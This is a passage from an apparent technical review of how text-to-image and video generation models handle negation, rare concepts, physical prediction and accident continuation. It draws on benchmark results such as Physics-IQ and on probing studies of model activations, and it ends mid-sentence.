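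Less famous requests of the same kind, such as a brandy glass filled to the rim or a pressure gauge with an unusual reading, and a wider range of cases would be more informative. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* drew its target times from 48 quarter-hour positions. Cazzaniga used only three target times, but on three kinds of clock, so the models that passed must have learned more than one picture. They may still have learned to draw these clocks from large numbers of clock images.

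### Requests to leave something out

Models also often draw what a prompt tells them to leave out. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup" on eleven configurations of open image models. The cup had to appear in both cases. For colours, the success rate fell from 85.0% with the positive prompt to 31.3% with the negated one. In 41.5% of failed requirements across the whole benchmark, the image showed exactly what the prompt had ruled out.

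Unlike in the clock and wine examples, a model that ignored the colour and drew a typical cup would usually pass, because most cups are not red. The failures suggest that the word "red" makes a red cup more likely even when "non-" comes before it. The researchers did not run the prompt "a cup" for comparison, so the size of this effect is unknown.

A weak model can do well on a test of negated requirements by accident. Stable Diffusion 1.5, by far the oldest model in the comparison, satisfied 44.1% of single negated requirements, while the much newer FLUX.2-klein-9B satisfied 29.0%. But Stable Diffusion 1.5 also satisfied only 36.1% of single positive requirements, compared with 72.8% for the newer model. It often omitted a property whether the prompt requested it or ruled it out.

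*T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) found that some commercial models handle negation somewhat better than open models. The score is how strongly a concept appears under a positive prompt minus how strongly it appears under the negated one. A model that always follows both prompts would score 1, and one that ignores the negation would score 0. On the same 1,200 prompt pairs, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093, while three open models averaged 0.027. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored about 0.09 on a smaller set, and Midjourney v7 did no better than the open models.

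These automated scores understate how often the models succeed. When people checked images from two open models, they rated the negated concept as largely absent in 8.2% of cases, compared with 1.0% for the software. But they still saw the concept in 87.3% of the images from negated prompts, so the models do usually fail. Neither study tested the GPT 2.5 models that passed the clock test.

The open models handled negation best when the prompt used a familiar word for the opposite, such as "dirty" instead of "clean", and worst with phrases such as "no streetlights". This would be expected from training on captions, which mostly describe what a picture contains. Many pictures therefore match "dirty", while few captions list what is missing.

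### How often a concept appears in training data

When a training set is public, researchers can test whether rare concepts cause more failures. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five public collections of captioned images. The researchers searched the captions for each concept, used image-tagging software to look for it in the pictures, and identified the examples where both matched. They then compared the counts with the performance of 34 models, including 24 image generators.

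Performance rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

performance ≈ a + b · log₁₀(number of examples)

If b were 5 points, for instance, each tenfold increase in examples would add 5 points, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples would help only as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Over two thirds of the concepts almost never appeared in the data, so even a much larger dataset would cover many of them poorly.

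The evidence linking performance to a concept's frequency in the training data is stronger for recognising images than for generating them. The recognition models were versions of CLIP, which matches images with text. Their trend persisted after the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, so near-copies are less likely to explain it. For generators, the main result uses an automatic score for how attractive the images are, though Udandarao and colleagues report similar trends for how well the images match their prompts and for human ratings. The generators date from the period of Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, and the study did not vary a concept's frequency to test whether a generator's output changed.

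*Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that four image models reproduced concepts less faithfully when those concepts were rare in natural images. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) presents a method for estimating how many training images a generator needs before it can recognisably imitate a person or an art style.

*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) examines pairs of concepts. It uses pointwise mutual information:

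PMI(x, y) = log [p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))]

Here p(x, y) is the share of captions that contain both words, while p(x) and p(y) are the shares that contain each one. PMI is zero when two words occur together as often as chance would predict, and negative when they do so less often. For CLIP models, PMI correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.97), and accuracy differed by 14% between images in the top and bottom 5% of PMI values. CLIP can therefore have trouble recognising a common object when it appears alongside things it is rarely paired with.

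Wine glasses and clocks are both common, so a shortage of examples of the object cannot explain the failures with them. Only a particular state of each is rare, and the usual state greatly outnumbers it. *RADIANCE* (2026) calls this "prior dominance", in which the common form of an object suppresses a rare attribute, as when a request for a dolphin with thorns produces an ordinary dolphin. An ocarina, a small wind instrument, is different because the object itself is rare. Stable Diffusion models failed to draw one correctly in tests by Udandarao and colleagues, but not because a more common kind of ocarina took its place.

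*Role Bias in Diffusion Models* (2025) suggests that failures on rare actions depend more on whether there is a common alternative than on rarity alone. When the prompt asked for a mouse chasing a cat, image models tended to draw the cat chasing the mouse. They succeeded with a mouse chasing a boy, which is similarly rare according to the paper. A boy chasing a mouse is less familiar than a cat chasing a mouse, so the models were less likely to swap the roles.

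Researchers could also measure how rare a request is instead of assuming it. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) counts phrases for object numbers and spatial relations in the captions of LAION-2B, a large public dataset. A similar count could show how often books appear with nails, or coins with screws. Public datasets may be a useful guide even to commercial models with secret training data. Udandarao and colleagues found correlations between 0.63 and 0.97 in concept frequencies across four public datasets that differed greatly in size and selection.

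## What goes wrong when a video model has to continue a real scene?

Researchers can stop a film of a real event partway, let a model continue it and compare the model's ending with the real one. Motamed, Culp and colleagues did this in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2026), which introduced the Physics-IQ benchmark. They filmed 66 short experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. The best of the eight model configurations they tested scored 29.5, on a scale where a second recording of the same experiment scores 100.

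### Predicting the next five seconds

The experiments cover solid objects, liquids, heat, light and magnetism. Motamed and colleagues filmed each one twice from three fixed camera positions and kept eight seconds of each recording. A model receives either the first three seconds or only the last frame of those three seconds, usually with a description that doesn't reveal the outcome, and generates the remaining five seconds. In the domino scene, that last frame shows the first domino tipping but not yet touching the second.

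Software finds the moving parts of each video from changes in pixel values between frames. It then compares the real and generated motion using intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels that move in both videos divided by the number that move in either. Spatial IoU compares where motion occurs at any time in the videos, while spatiotemporal IoU also requires it to occur at the right moment. If the right dominoes fall a second too late, spatial IoU is high but spatiotemporal IoU is low. Weighted spatial IoU also accounts for how much motion occurs at each place. A fourth measure, the mean squared error between pixel values, penalises changes such as an object changing colour.

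Because real events never repeat exactly, two recordings of the same experiment had an average spatial IoU of 0.678 and a spatiotemporal IoU of 0.535. Motamed and colleagues therefore scaled the scores so that the level of agreement between two real recordings counts as 100.

All the models tested are now old, including the first Sora, Runway Gen 3 and Pika 1.0. VideoPoet had the best score of any model when it received several frames, but scored 20.3 with a single frame. In a separate test, people compared real clips with generated ones and judged the generated clip more physically plausible in only 3 of 200 cases.

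Motamed and colleagues also concluded that visual realism is unrelated to physical understanding. To measure realism, they showed Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of real and generated videos and asked it to pick out the generated one. It was right 55.6% of the time for Sora, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 75% to 87% of the time for the other models. Sora's videos were therefore the most realistic by this measure, but Sora had the lowest physics score, 10.0.

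The correlation between realism and physics was −0.46, which was not statistically significant, but eight results are too few to show that there is no relationship. Without Sora, the correlation becomes about +0.2. Sora also lost points for cutting to new camera angles, which is more a failure to follow the prompt than a failure of physics. Individual videos are better evidence that realism does not guarantee correct physics. For example, when a burning match was about to enter water, Runway Gen 3 produced a photorealistic sequence in which a candle appeared and lit up.

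*PhysLoop* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a physics simulation of the requested event and a video generator then makes the result look realistic. On a five-point scale, people gave the simulations alone 3.94 for physical plausibility and 2.59 for realism. The video generator Seedance 2.5, working alone on the same requests, scored 3.80 for plausibility and 4.29 for realism.

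### Later scores, and what they measure

Newer models score much higher on Physics-IQ, but the test itself has also changed. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, checked the 198 videos used for testing. They found unclear prompts for 69 of them and irrelevant movement in 59. One prompt, for example, described a paintbrush on a rotating platform when only the brush rotated. They rewrote the prompts, removed the irrelevant movement from the scoring and gave every video equal weight. The new score for a video is

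s = ¼ · [min(1, S/S*) + min(1, T/T*) + min(1, W/W*) + min(1, E*/E)]

where S, T and W are the spatial, spatiotemporal and weighted IoU, E is the mean squared error, and the starred values come from comparing the two real recordings. If the recordings have a spatial IoU of 0.68 and the model reaches 0.34, for example, the first term is 0.5.

The two versions often give the same videos similar scores. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) reports both scores for six model set-ups, and they differ by at most 1.4 points. The table combines these two studies of Physics-IQ with *PhysLoop*, the technical report *Cosmos 3* (2026), and *StrucPhysVideo* (2026), which presents a model trained with physics-focused captions.

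| Model | Version of the test | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora | Original | 10.0 | Motamed and colleagues |
| VideoPoet, given several frames | Original | 29.5 | Motamed and colleagues |
| Cosmos3-Super, given one frame | Original | 43.8 | *Cosmos 3* |
| Cosmos3-Super, given three seconds | Original | 59.7 | *Cosmos 3* |
| Sora 2, in April 2026 | Verified | 26.5 | Rädsch and colleagues |
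| MiniMax H3 | Verified | 28.1 | Chen, Li and colleagues |
| Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | Verified | 31.7 | Chen, Li and colleagues |
| Wan 2.2 | Verified | 32.2 | Rädsch and colleagues |
| Grok Imagine Video | Verified | 34.8 | Rädsch and colleagues |
| StrucPhysVideo | Verified | 45.5 | *StrucPhysVideo* |
| Seedance 2.5 | Verified | 48.1 | Chen, Li and colleagues |

Cosmos3-Super gained 16 points when it received three seconds of video instead of one frame, probably because a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving. Its score rose further, to 63.4, when the developers generated several continuations and used a separate model to choose among them. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026), which introduced this method, notes that the separate model captures weight and friction only to a limited extent. Seedance 2.5's score rose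 to 52.1 as part of the *PhysLoop* system with GPT-6 Astra as the language model, and to 53.75 in a variant with Claude Opus 5.

The score also depends on things other than physics. With the original prompts, Sora 2 scored 40.6 on the corrected test in October 2025 but 15.7 in April 2026. The October figure comes from a single run, but the drop is far larger than the variation between the later runs. The rewritten prompts raised the April score to 26.5, largely by reducing unwanted camera movement.

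*What One Sample Cannot See* (2026) examines why a model can score higher when it uses fewer denoising steps. One possible reason it tests is that the videos vary less between random starts without coming closer to reality. A test that compares videos with a single real recording can reward this. Suppose chance shifts the final position of a real ball with variance σ². A perfect simulator would vary just as much, so its expected squared error would be 2σ². A model that always put the ball in the average position would have an expected squared error of σ².

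Motamed and colleagues describe unusual scenes, such as the interrupted dominoes, as out-of-distribution, but other scenes, such as a teapot on a turntable, are ordinary. The overall score therefore doesn't show how much worse a model does when the outcome is unusual.

### Accidents that the models avoid

Peddi and colleagues used only scenes in which a routine continuation is wrong. Of their 1,487 clips, 1,373 come from OOPS, a collection of mishap videos, and 114 from recordings of cooking mistakes. They cut each clip at the point where the accident became unavoidable. Two people independently marked this point in 100 clips, and their answers differed by an average of 0.03 seconds.

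Peddi and colleagues then used four models to continue the clips, with and without a warning in the prompt. Wan-VACE and Cosmos3-Super are open models, and Wan-2.7 and PixVerse are commercial services. The human ratings cover a subset of 510 clips because the commercial services were expensive. Raters compared each continuation with the real one and judged whether it showed the same event or a different outcome, or said they couldn't decide. They also judged whether the motion was physically realistic. The percentages in the table include only clips that the raters could decide.

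| Model | Same event, no warning | Same event, warning | Realistic, no warning | Realistic, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan-2.7 | 14.0 | 62.2 | 45.3 | 57.4 |
| Cosmos3-Super | 10.0 | 16.2 | 33.3 | 43.2 |
| PixVerse | 8.3 | 9.3 | 23.2 | 22.9 |
| Wan-VACE | 6.8 | 19.4 | 21.2 | 7.7 |

When the models had no warning of the accident, they usually kept the look of the scene but reverted to familiar, calm, routine movement, even though the opening frames already showed the accident beginning.

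A separate model that can interpret video wrote the warnings from only the part of each clip before the cut. Each warning says whether something is about to go wrong, what it is and what will probably follow. Wan-2.7 matched the real event much more often when given these warnings. Many of the openings therefore contained enough evidence to predict the accident, and Wan-2.7 was able to show it. Its main difficulty was choosing that outcome without being told. The other three models still failed in most cases with a warning, just as models asked to show unusual tools improved little when the prompt stated the outcome.

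The size of Wan-2.7's improvement is uncertain. The 95% interval around 62.2% runs from 46.3% to 77.8%, about what a sample of 37 clips would give, so the raters could apparently reach a verdict on only a few dozen of the model's continuations. Even the bottom of that interval is far above 14.0%, though. If the other percentages rest on similar numbers of clips, the models differ by only a few clips when given no warning.

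The clips on which raters could reach a verdict also differed between conditions, so comparing continuations of the same openings is a better guide to the warning's effect than the differences in the table. In that comparison, Peddi and colleagues found that the warning added 47.1 percentage points for Wan-2.7, 11.8 for Cosmos3-Super, 10.0 for Wan-VACE and 5.1 for PixVerse.

Wan-2.7 showed almost no improvement when rated by an automatic judge, with its same-event rate rising from 12.3% to 13.2%. The judge's same-event percentages are all consistent with a sample of 106 clips, which would make the rise a single clip. The judge was also poor at deciding whether two events matched. It agreed with people on 76.7% of the videos used to test it, but always answering "different outcome" would have been right for 78.3%. Its result is therefore weak evidence against the improvement that people saw.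 Only the judge rated the full set of 1,487 clips, where a warning raised the same-event rate from 3.0% to 6.3% for Cosmos3-Super and from 4.7% to 7.1% for Wan-VACE.

Realism fell clearly only in Wan-VACE, where the warning made the accident more likely but the motion less believable. Peddi and colleagues suggest that rapid falls and spills are harder to generate than calm movement. They also suggest that the amount of video each model receives may matter. Wan-VACE uses up to 41 earlier frames, about 2.5 seconds, and the routine movement in them may counteract the warning. Cosmos3-Super uses only the last five frames, about 0.2 seconds, so the text may have more influence. Wan-2.7 regenerates the whole clip instead of adding frames to the end, which may help it move smoothly into the accident. These explanations are plausible, but the models differ in too many other ways for this comparison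 to confirm them.

### When one event causes the next

Many scenes involve a chain of events, such as a ball hitting a block, which falls and sets something else moving. In *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on 50 such scenes, giving each model the first frame and a text prompt. The scenes were computer simulations, so the researchers knew every event and could change one object and run the scene again.

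When the prompt described only the starting state, the models averaged a spatial IoU of 0.194 and a spatiotemporal IoU of 0.043. They produced some motion in the right places but rarely at the right time. The best model, Wan 2.2 A14B, reached a spatial IoU of 0.312 and a spatiotemporal IoU of 0.080.

A prompt describing the whole chain of events helped the models show the right events more than the right motion. An automatic system answered questions about which events occurred and in what order, and the average score rose from 0.193 to 0.325. Spatiotemporal IoU rose only from 0.043 to 0.067. To test how much of the remaining error came from timing, Li, Xu and colleagues shifted and stretched the generated videos in time to best fit the simulations. This raised the IoU only to 0.086, or 0.104 when different parts of a video could stretch by different amounts, so wrong timing explains only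 part of the error.

Some of that error would be hard for any model to avoid. A single frame doesn't show friction or exact weight, and a slight difference early in a chain of collisions can change everything after it. Even the repeated recordings in Physics-IQ had a spatiotemporal IoU of only 0.535. The simulated images may also differ from the real footage in the models' training data.

Changing the scene is a fairer test in this respect because it shows whether a model responds to a cause at all. Li, Xu and colleagues deleted, moved or resized one object, or changed its mass, and compared the new video with the original across 225 such pairs. In some pairs, the two generated videos were nearly identical although the change should have had a large effect. In others, the model also altered movement that should have stayed the same. The overlap for such movement reached only about 0.25 to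 0.30 in the best cases.

The researchers also examined 90 videos to find where each first went wrong. In 84.4% of them, the first failure was that objects didn't stay consistent or an expected event didn't happen. The other 15.6% first failed at a later stage, such as the order of events or the final outcome. Early mistakes then changed the rest of the video, so later events went missing, took a different course or happened twice.

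Errors of this kind would become more common in a longer chain even if every step were equally hard. In *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models*, Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues (2026) used simulated balls to look for a further cause. Predictions got worse as the number of dependent collisions grew, and more denoising steps did not prevent this. The decline largely disappeared in videos of the same length with a single ball, so video length was not the main problem.

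In a chain of collisions, each one depends on the result of the one before, so a model has to work them out in sequence. A standard video diffusion model revises all the frames together at every denoising step. Diaz Chao and colleagues prove that, when the opening fully determines the video, extra denoising steps add no sequential computation beyond what the network can do in one pass. A long enough chain can therefore require more sequential steps than a fixed network can perform.

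### Why errors grow over a rollout

Generating a video in short chunks lets the model perform more steps in sequence, because it finishes one chunk before starting the next. But each chunk also carries over errors from the previous one. For example, if a model is continuing a video of a rolling ball and the ball loses 5% of its speed at every join, then by the fifth chunk, after four joins, it moves at 0.95⁴ = 81% of its original speed. Over the five chunks, it travels about 90% of the correct distance.

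In practice the loss may not stay at 5%. In ordinary training the model continues frames from real videos, but in a rollout it has to continue its own frames, which may contain a slightly blurred face or a bent table leg. Such frames can lie outside the model's training support. The next chunk may then contain larger mistakes, which take its last frames even further from real video.

Peddi and colleagues saw several signs of this in Wan-VACE's rollouts. Motion became erratic, and people and backgrounds gradually changed from chunk to chunk. The model could no longer match the scene to its original layout once the early frames had left its context. The researchers tried to correct these problems during generation by smoothing the motion and reusing internal features from earlier chunks, but any effect was too small to distinguish from measurement noise.

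However, accumulated error cannot explain most of the failures in the accident study. Half of the OOPS clips last no more than 3.15 seconds, and typically about half of a clip comes after the cut. Wan-VACE generates 2.5 seconds at a time, so one chunk was usually enough, yet it still missed most accidents. The cooking clips were longer and required several chunks.

A rollout can also lose information that the model needs, such as an object's speed. A single frame doesn't show speed, and a short context gives a less exact estimate of it than a long one. If a model can locate a steadily moving object equally well in every frame, estimating its speed from the first and last of Cosmos3-Super's five frames gives an error about 15 times as large as using the first and last of Wan-VACE's 41. If an object leaves the picture, the model loses all record of what it looked like and where it was going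 once every frame that showed it has passed out of the context.

### Training on the model's own output

One response is to train the model to continue from its own imperfect frames, since it will receive similar ones in use. Self Forcing (Huang et al., 2025) does this by having the model generate a video in sequence during training, with its earlier frames as context for later ones. The training signal is based on the whole video, so it also reflects mistakes that build up over time.

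Related methods also reduce this mismatch. Diffusion Forcing, from 2024, adds a different amount of noise to each frame during training, so the model learns to work from imperfect context. Rolling Forcing, published in 2026, denoises a moving group of frames together, with more noise in the later ones, so the model can correct neighbouring frames together before any of them is final. The method also keeps the opening frames as a permanent reference, which helps prevent gradual changes in appearance.

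These methods all address the difference between real and generated context, but none of them supplies missing information. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Memento* that chunk-by-chunk generation in general passes on what earlier frames showed, but not what the model computed while generating them. If the last frames don't show a ball's speed, training on such frames can only teach the model to guess a typical speed.

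These methods probably do little to stop models reverting to familiar outcomes, either. Self Forcing trains the model to produce videos that are statistically like its target data. If most of those videos show people who keep their balance, a video in which a stumble turns into a steady run may still match the data well.

### Writing the hidden state into the picture

Tian and colleagues' method, also called Memento, trains models on videos that make the hidden information visible. In an addition problem, each frame shows the running total. A moving ball leaves a trail whose shape indicates its velocity. The model generates a video in short passes, and each pass receives only the original instruction and the last frame of the previous pass. After training, the model has to draw the running total or the trail itself.

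The researchers fine-tuned Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, an open video model, on six tasks. In the version shown in the table, the two tasks with bouncing balls have four equal intervals of motion, and the other tasks have four dependent steps. Every condition used the same training examples and the same number of generated frames. The figures are the share of new examples the model got right.

| Task | One pass | One pass, state visible | Four passes | Four passes, state visible (Memento) |
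|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Turning a die | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Maze with points to visit in order | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Ball bouncing under gravity | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| Ball bouncing inside a polygon | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| Average | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.66 |

The arithmetic results support Diaz Chao and colleagues' explanation. The model did well when it drew the running total in the frame and generated the video in passes, but neither change helped alone. Without separate passes, the model generated all the frames together, so no total was final before the model needed it for the next step. Extra computation doesn't explain the improvement, because the single-pass model's average stayed at 0.16 when it used 200 denoising steps instead of 50.

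The model continued bouncing balls less successfully when the rollout lost their velocity. With four passes and no trail, success under gravity fell from 0.29 to 0.09. In one example, the ball lost its motion after the first join and continued in small hops along the floor. Adding the trail to the four passes raised success to 0.42. Passing on several frames would also preserve some of the velocity without a trail, but Tian and colleagues did not test this.

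Memento improved the physical tasks much less than the arithmetic. An ordinary frame already shows part of a ball's state, so there was less to gain from showing the rest. The model must also read the velocity from the shape of a trail, whereas a running total is an exact number. Small errors in position and velocity build up across the passes. The scoring is also strict, since the ball must stay within two radii of its correct position in at least 80% of the frames. When Tian and colleagues doubled the number of steps to eight, Memento still averaged 0.54 over all six tasks, compared with 0.07 for a single pass. But success fell to 0.32 for the ball under gravity and 0.08 for the ball in the polygon.

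This method would be difficult to apply to a scene like the child's stumble. Tian and colleagues chose by hand what each task should display, trained with the correct values, and made a separate version of the model for each task and number of steps. Nobody has labelled the child's balance or the grip of the shoes in a film of a real accident, and it is not obvious how to draw them. The models were also tested on new cases of the same tasks they had trained on, so the results do not show whether visible state would help with speeds or events outside the training data.

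## Do the models know physics that their videos do not show?

When a basketball in a generated video stops in mid-air, the network may never have learned how things fall, or its layers may have represented the fall correctly at some point and the process that turns noise into a video then lost that information.

A model may show an object falling incorrectly because it never learned the correct motion, or because it learned the motion but loses that information during generation. In the first case, researchers should find no trace of the correct motion in the network's activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another, and only different training or a different design would help. In the second case, they should find such traces, and a small intervention might repair the video without teaching the model anything new.

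The evidence so far is mixed. The failures at unfamiliar speeds suggest that the models lack some knowledge of physics, but Wan-2.7 showed far more accidents when given a text warning, which suggests that it had learned more than its videos showed. *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (2025) reports that objects fall too slowly, and that an adapter, a small trained addition to the model, partly corrects this. The adapter may have brought out knowledge already in the model, or its training may have supplied what was missing.

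### Reading speed and gravity from the activations

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read one quantity from a network's activations, while the network itself stays unchanged. A linear probe uses a weighted sum:

q̂ = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations for a clip and q̂ is the estimated quantity, such as a ball's speed. Researchers fit w and b on clips with known speeds and test the probe on other clips. The usual score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always predicting the average.

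In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) probed three open video generators. They simulated 200 clips each of a rolling ball, a collision and a thrown ball, so they knew every physical value. They added noise to each clip, passed it through the generator once and recorded the activations. The table shows the probes' R² when signal and noise were equally strong. The figures in brackets show the gain over a similar probe on the network's input (the noisy clip and a clean first frame).

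| Quantity | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a rolling ball | 0.98 (+0.14) | 0.98 (+0.13) | 0.91 (+0.13) |
| Launch angle of a thrown ball | 0.95 (+0.69) | 0.92 (+0.58) | 0.83 (+0.65) |
| Strength of gravity | 0.92 (+0.65) | 0.90 (+0.69) | 0.61 (+0.31) |
| Total momentum of two balls | 0.74 (+0.24) | 0.76 (+0.54) | 0.58 (−0.01) |
| Angle at which two balls approach | 0.54 (+0.59) | 0.33 (+0.31) | 0.03 (−0.02) |

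These scores come from the patches on and just around the objects. For a single ball, these patches make up 1–2% of the total but hold most of the readable information about its motion. In Wan, averaging over all patches instead lowered the probe's R² for gravity from 0.92 to 0.13.

The activations at the ball's position in one compressed frame predicted gravity with an R² of 0.41 to 0.81, compared with 0.07 to 0.12 for the clean compressed frame itself. A single picture doesn't show acceleration, so the network must have combined information from several frames and stored the result at the ball's position.

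A probe with many adjustable weights can fit almost any data, so Kneifl and colleagues also trained probes on shuffled labels. Those probes had an average R² of −0.056 on new clips, which makes it unlikely that the probing method alone produced the high scores.

However, the generators in this test received noisy copies of correct videos, so the scores show that a network can extract motion from a video it is given. When it generates a video from pure noise, it has no correct motion to extract.

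### Possible and impossible events

Esmati and colleagues trained probes to tell physically possible clips from impossible ones, such as a clip in which an object disappears behind a screen. The clips came from the existing benchmarks IntPhys and InfLevel.

The researchers wanted the activations that a generator would have produced if it had made these clips itself. Adding random noise to a clip does not give them, because the result is usually not a state the generator would pass through on its way to that clip. With a deterministic sampler, each starting noise leads to exactly one video, so Esmati and colleagues ran the sampler backwards. During generation, each step moves the current state z a short way in the direction v that the network predicts:

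z_next = z + Δt · v(z, t)

Reversing this step exactly would require the network's prediction at the earlier state, which is not yet known. The researchers used the prediction at the later state instead:

z_previous ≈ z − Δt · v(z, t)

After 100 such steps, the generator could rebuild the original clip from the resulting noise pattern with only minor flaws. The researchers recorded the activations during these steps and averaged them over all patches before fitting the probes.

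Halfway along this path, probes on the smallest version of Wan 2.1 classified 81.27% of clips correctly, averaged over the layers and both benchmarks. Guessing would give 50%. Probes on V-JEPA 2, a video network trained to predict missing content rather than generate pixels, reached 71.36%. On the harder IntPhys 2, which has realistic scenes and moving cameras, probes on all the models reached only about 55% to 68%.

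When the reversal used 20 steps instead of 100, the generator could still rebuild the clips well, but probe accuracy fell from 82% to 57%. Esmati and colleagues take this to mean that the physical information lies along the generator's exact path. That may hold for plausibility, but Kneifl and colleagues got their high scores for speed and gravity from clips with random noise added.

The main control was a probe on the compressed clips before they entered the network. It did no better than guessing, so Esmati and colleagues concluded that the transformer itself constructs the information. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) shows that this conclusion goes too far. Ghorbani calculated how much each part of the compressed clip changed from frame to frame, ignoring the direction of the change. A linear readout of these values picked out the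 impossible clip in 78% of IntPhys pairs.

A linear probe can miss such information because changes in opposite directions cancel out. For example, changes of +3 and −3 average to zero, while their sizes average to 3. Choosing between two matched clips is easier than judging one alone, so the 78% and the 81% are not directly comparable. But the information was clearly present in the input, and the transformer made it easier to read. Even an untrained network might do this to some extent, because its layers are also nonlinear. Esmati and colleagues did not test an untrained network or report a test with shuffled labels.

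Ghorbani also questions the idea that models "know more than they show", a phrase from the title of Esmati and colleagues' paper. At every denoising step, a diffusion model estimates the finished result from its activations and the noisy input. Even if a probe can read a quantity more easily from the activations than from this estimate, the estimate may contain the same information in a form that is harder for the probe to read.

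To test this, Ghorbani used models that generate human movement as joint positions, so the physics of each estimate can be calculated exactly. The readouts had to predict the balance of the finished movement and whether the body was off the ground. When Ghorbani tuned all the readouts with equal care, giving a readout a layer's activations as well as the model's own estimate improved the score by at most 0.01.

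The rate at which a jumping body fell was an exception. A fifth of the way through denoising, the layers of one model added about 0.08 to R², but the gain faded as the estimate became clearer. In one example, a body wrongly floated above the ground, and the estimate already showed it floating at that stage. There was little sign of correct physics in the models that was missing from their output, but these models do not generate pixels, so a video model might behave differently.

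### Does the model make valid videos more probable?

*LikePhys* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2025) tests models without probes. It uses a model's error in predicting noise as a rough measure of a video's probability under the model, since a lower error generally means a higher probability. The simulated clips form matched pairs that look alike, except that one clip breaks a physical law, for instance by showing a ball that bounces higher than gravity allows.

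The researchers add the same noise to both clips, at ten noise levels, and compare the average prediction errors L. The score is

error rate = share of pairs in which L(valid) ≥ L(impossible)

so guessing would give 50%. Across twelve scenes, the average error rates of twelve generators ranged from 43.6% for HunyuanVideo to 60.8% for AnimateDiff. The next table averages the results by type of physics, for all twelve models and for the best three.

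| Type of physics | All twelve models | HunyuanVideo | Wan 2.1 (14 billion parameters) | CogVideoX-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid objects (5 scenes) | 52% | 36% | 43% | 44% |
| Cloth (2 scenes) | 56% | 56% | 49% | 38% |
| Fluids (3 scenes) | 48% | 49% | 45% | 48% |
| Shadows (2 scenes) | 42% | 41% | 38% | 43% |

Yuan and colleagues say that error is highest for fluids, but in these averages it is highest for cloth. The averages also hide large differences between scenes. Wan's error rate was 13% on the pendulum pairs and 62% on the sliding-block pairs.

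On clips of waving cloth, eight of the twelve models had error rates of 77% or more. Random guessing would be wrong less often, so something made the impossible clips easier to denoise. Yuan and colleagues suggest that impossible events can be visually simpler than valid ones. In one of their impossible clips, parts of the cloth suddenly freeze, and a still patch is probably easier to predict than a fluttering one. The error rate therefore partly measures visual simplicity, even though the paired clips have the same colours and lighting.

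Still, the measure is somewhat related to what the models generate. The ranking of the twelve models by error rate agreed moderately with a ranking based on people's ratings of the physics in their videos (Kendall's τ = 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none).

Yuan and colleagues also applied their probability test to IntPhys, one of the two benchmarks on which the probes had done well. HunyuanVideo's error rate was 30.5%, but Wan's was 50.8%, no better than guessing. This is the clearest sign in these studies that information about plausibility can be readable from a model's activations without making possible clips more probable under the model. However, the probes read a 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan, while the probability test used the 14-billion-parameter version.

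Another weakness of both methods is that a model could pass without knowing physics. Impossible events are also unusual, so the model could pass by giving low probability to anything unfamiliar. It would then give low probability to a vanishing ball, but it might do the same for a child who stumbles and falls. A test would have to include rare but physically correct events to distinguish knowledge of physics from familiarity.

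### Changing the activations during generation

If the generator uses the information a probe reads, changing that information should change the video. Kneifl and colleagues tested this with a rolling ball. They chose 52 random starts from which the ball normally rolled left. Then, during only the first quarter of the denoising steps, they pushed the activations towards the pattern their probe associated with rolling right.

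The ball rolled right in 45% of the clips from Wan, 35% from CogVideoX-1.5 and 31% from Open-Sora 2.0. When the prompt asked for a ball that rolls right, it did so in only 30%, 2% and 4%. In a control that pushed towards rolling left instead, no ball turned right. But software could still confirm a leftward roll in only 77%, 50% and 33% of these control clips, so the push often disrupted the motion as well as directing it.

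This is good evidence that the generators use the information about direction, but there is no such evidence for gravity or speed. The probes for gravity and speed worked on activations averaged over many patches, and pushing activations along the directions they found spoiled the video before it changed the ball's course.

Esmati and colleagues disturbed Wan's layers one at a time during generation. Plausibility fell most when they added noise around layers 3 to 5, whereas their probes had worked best around layer 22 of 30. A layer where information is easy to read may therefore have little influence on the result. The test is partly circular because they used the same kind of probe to measure the plausibility of the new videos. Damage to an early layer also affects all later calculations, including those unrelated to physics.

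### How a ball gets stuck in mid-air

The strongest evidence that generation itself causes some of the errors comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?*. They followed a small version of Wan as it generated a basketball falling onto a wooden floor. In the first few of 50 denoising steps, each frame contained several candidate positions for the ball. By about the fifth step, only one remained in each frame.

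The attention that links the frames also takes into account how far apart two patches are. Wan encodes position by rotating each patch's internal vectors through angles proportional to its coordinates. The match between two patches then depends on terms of the form

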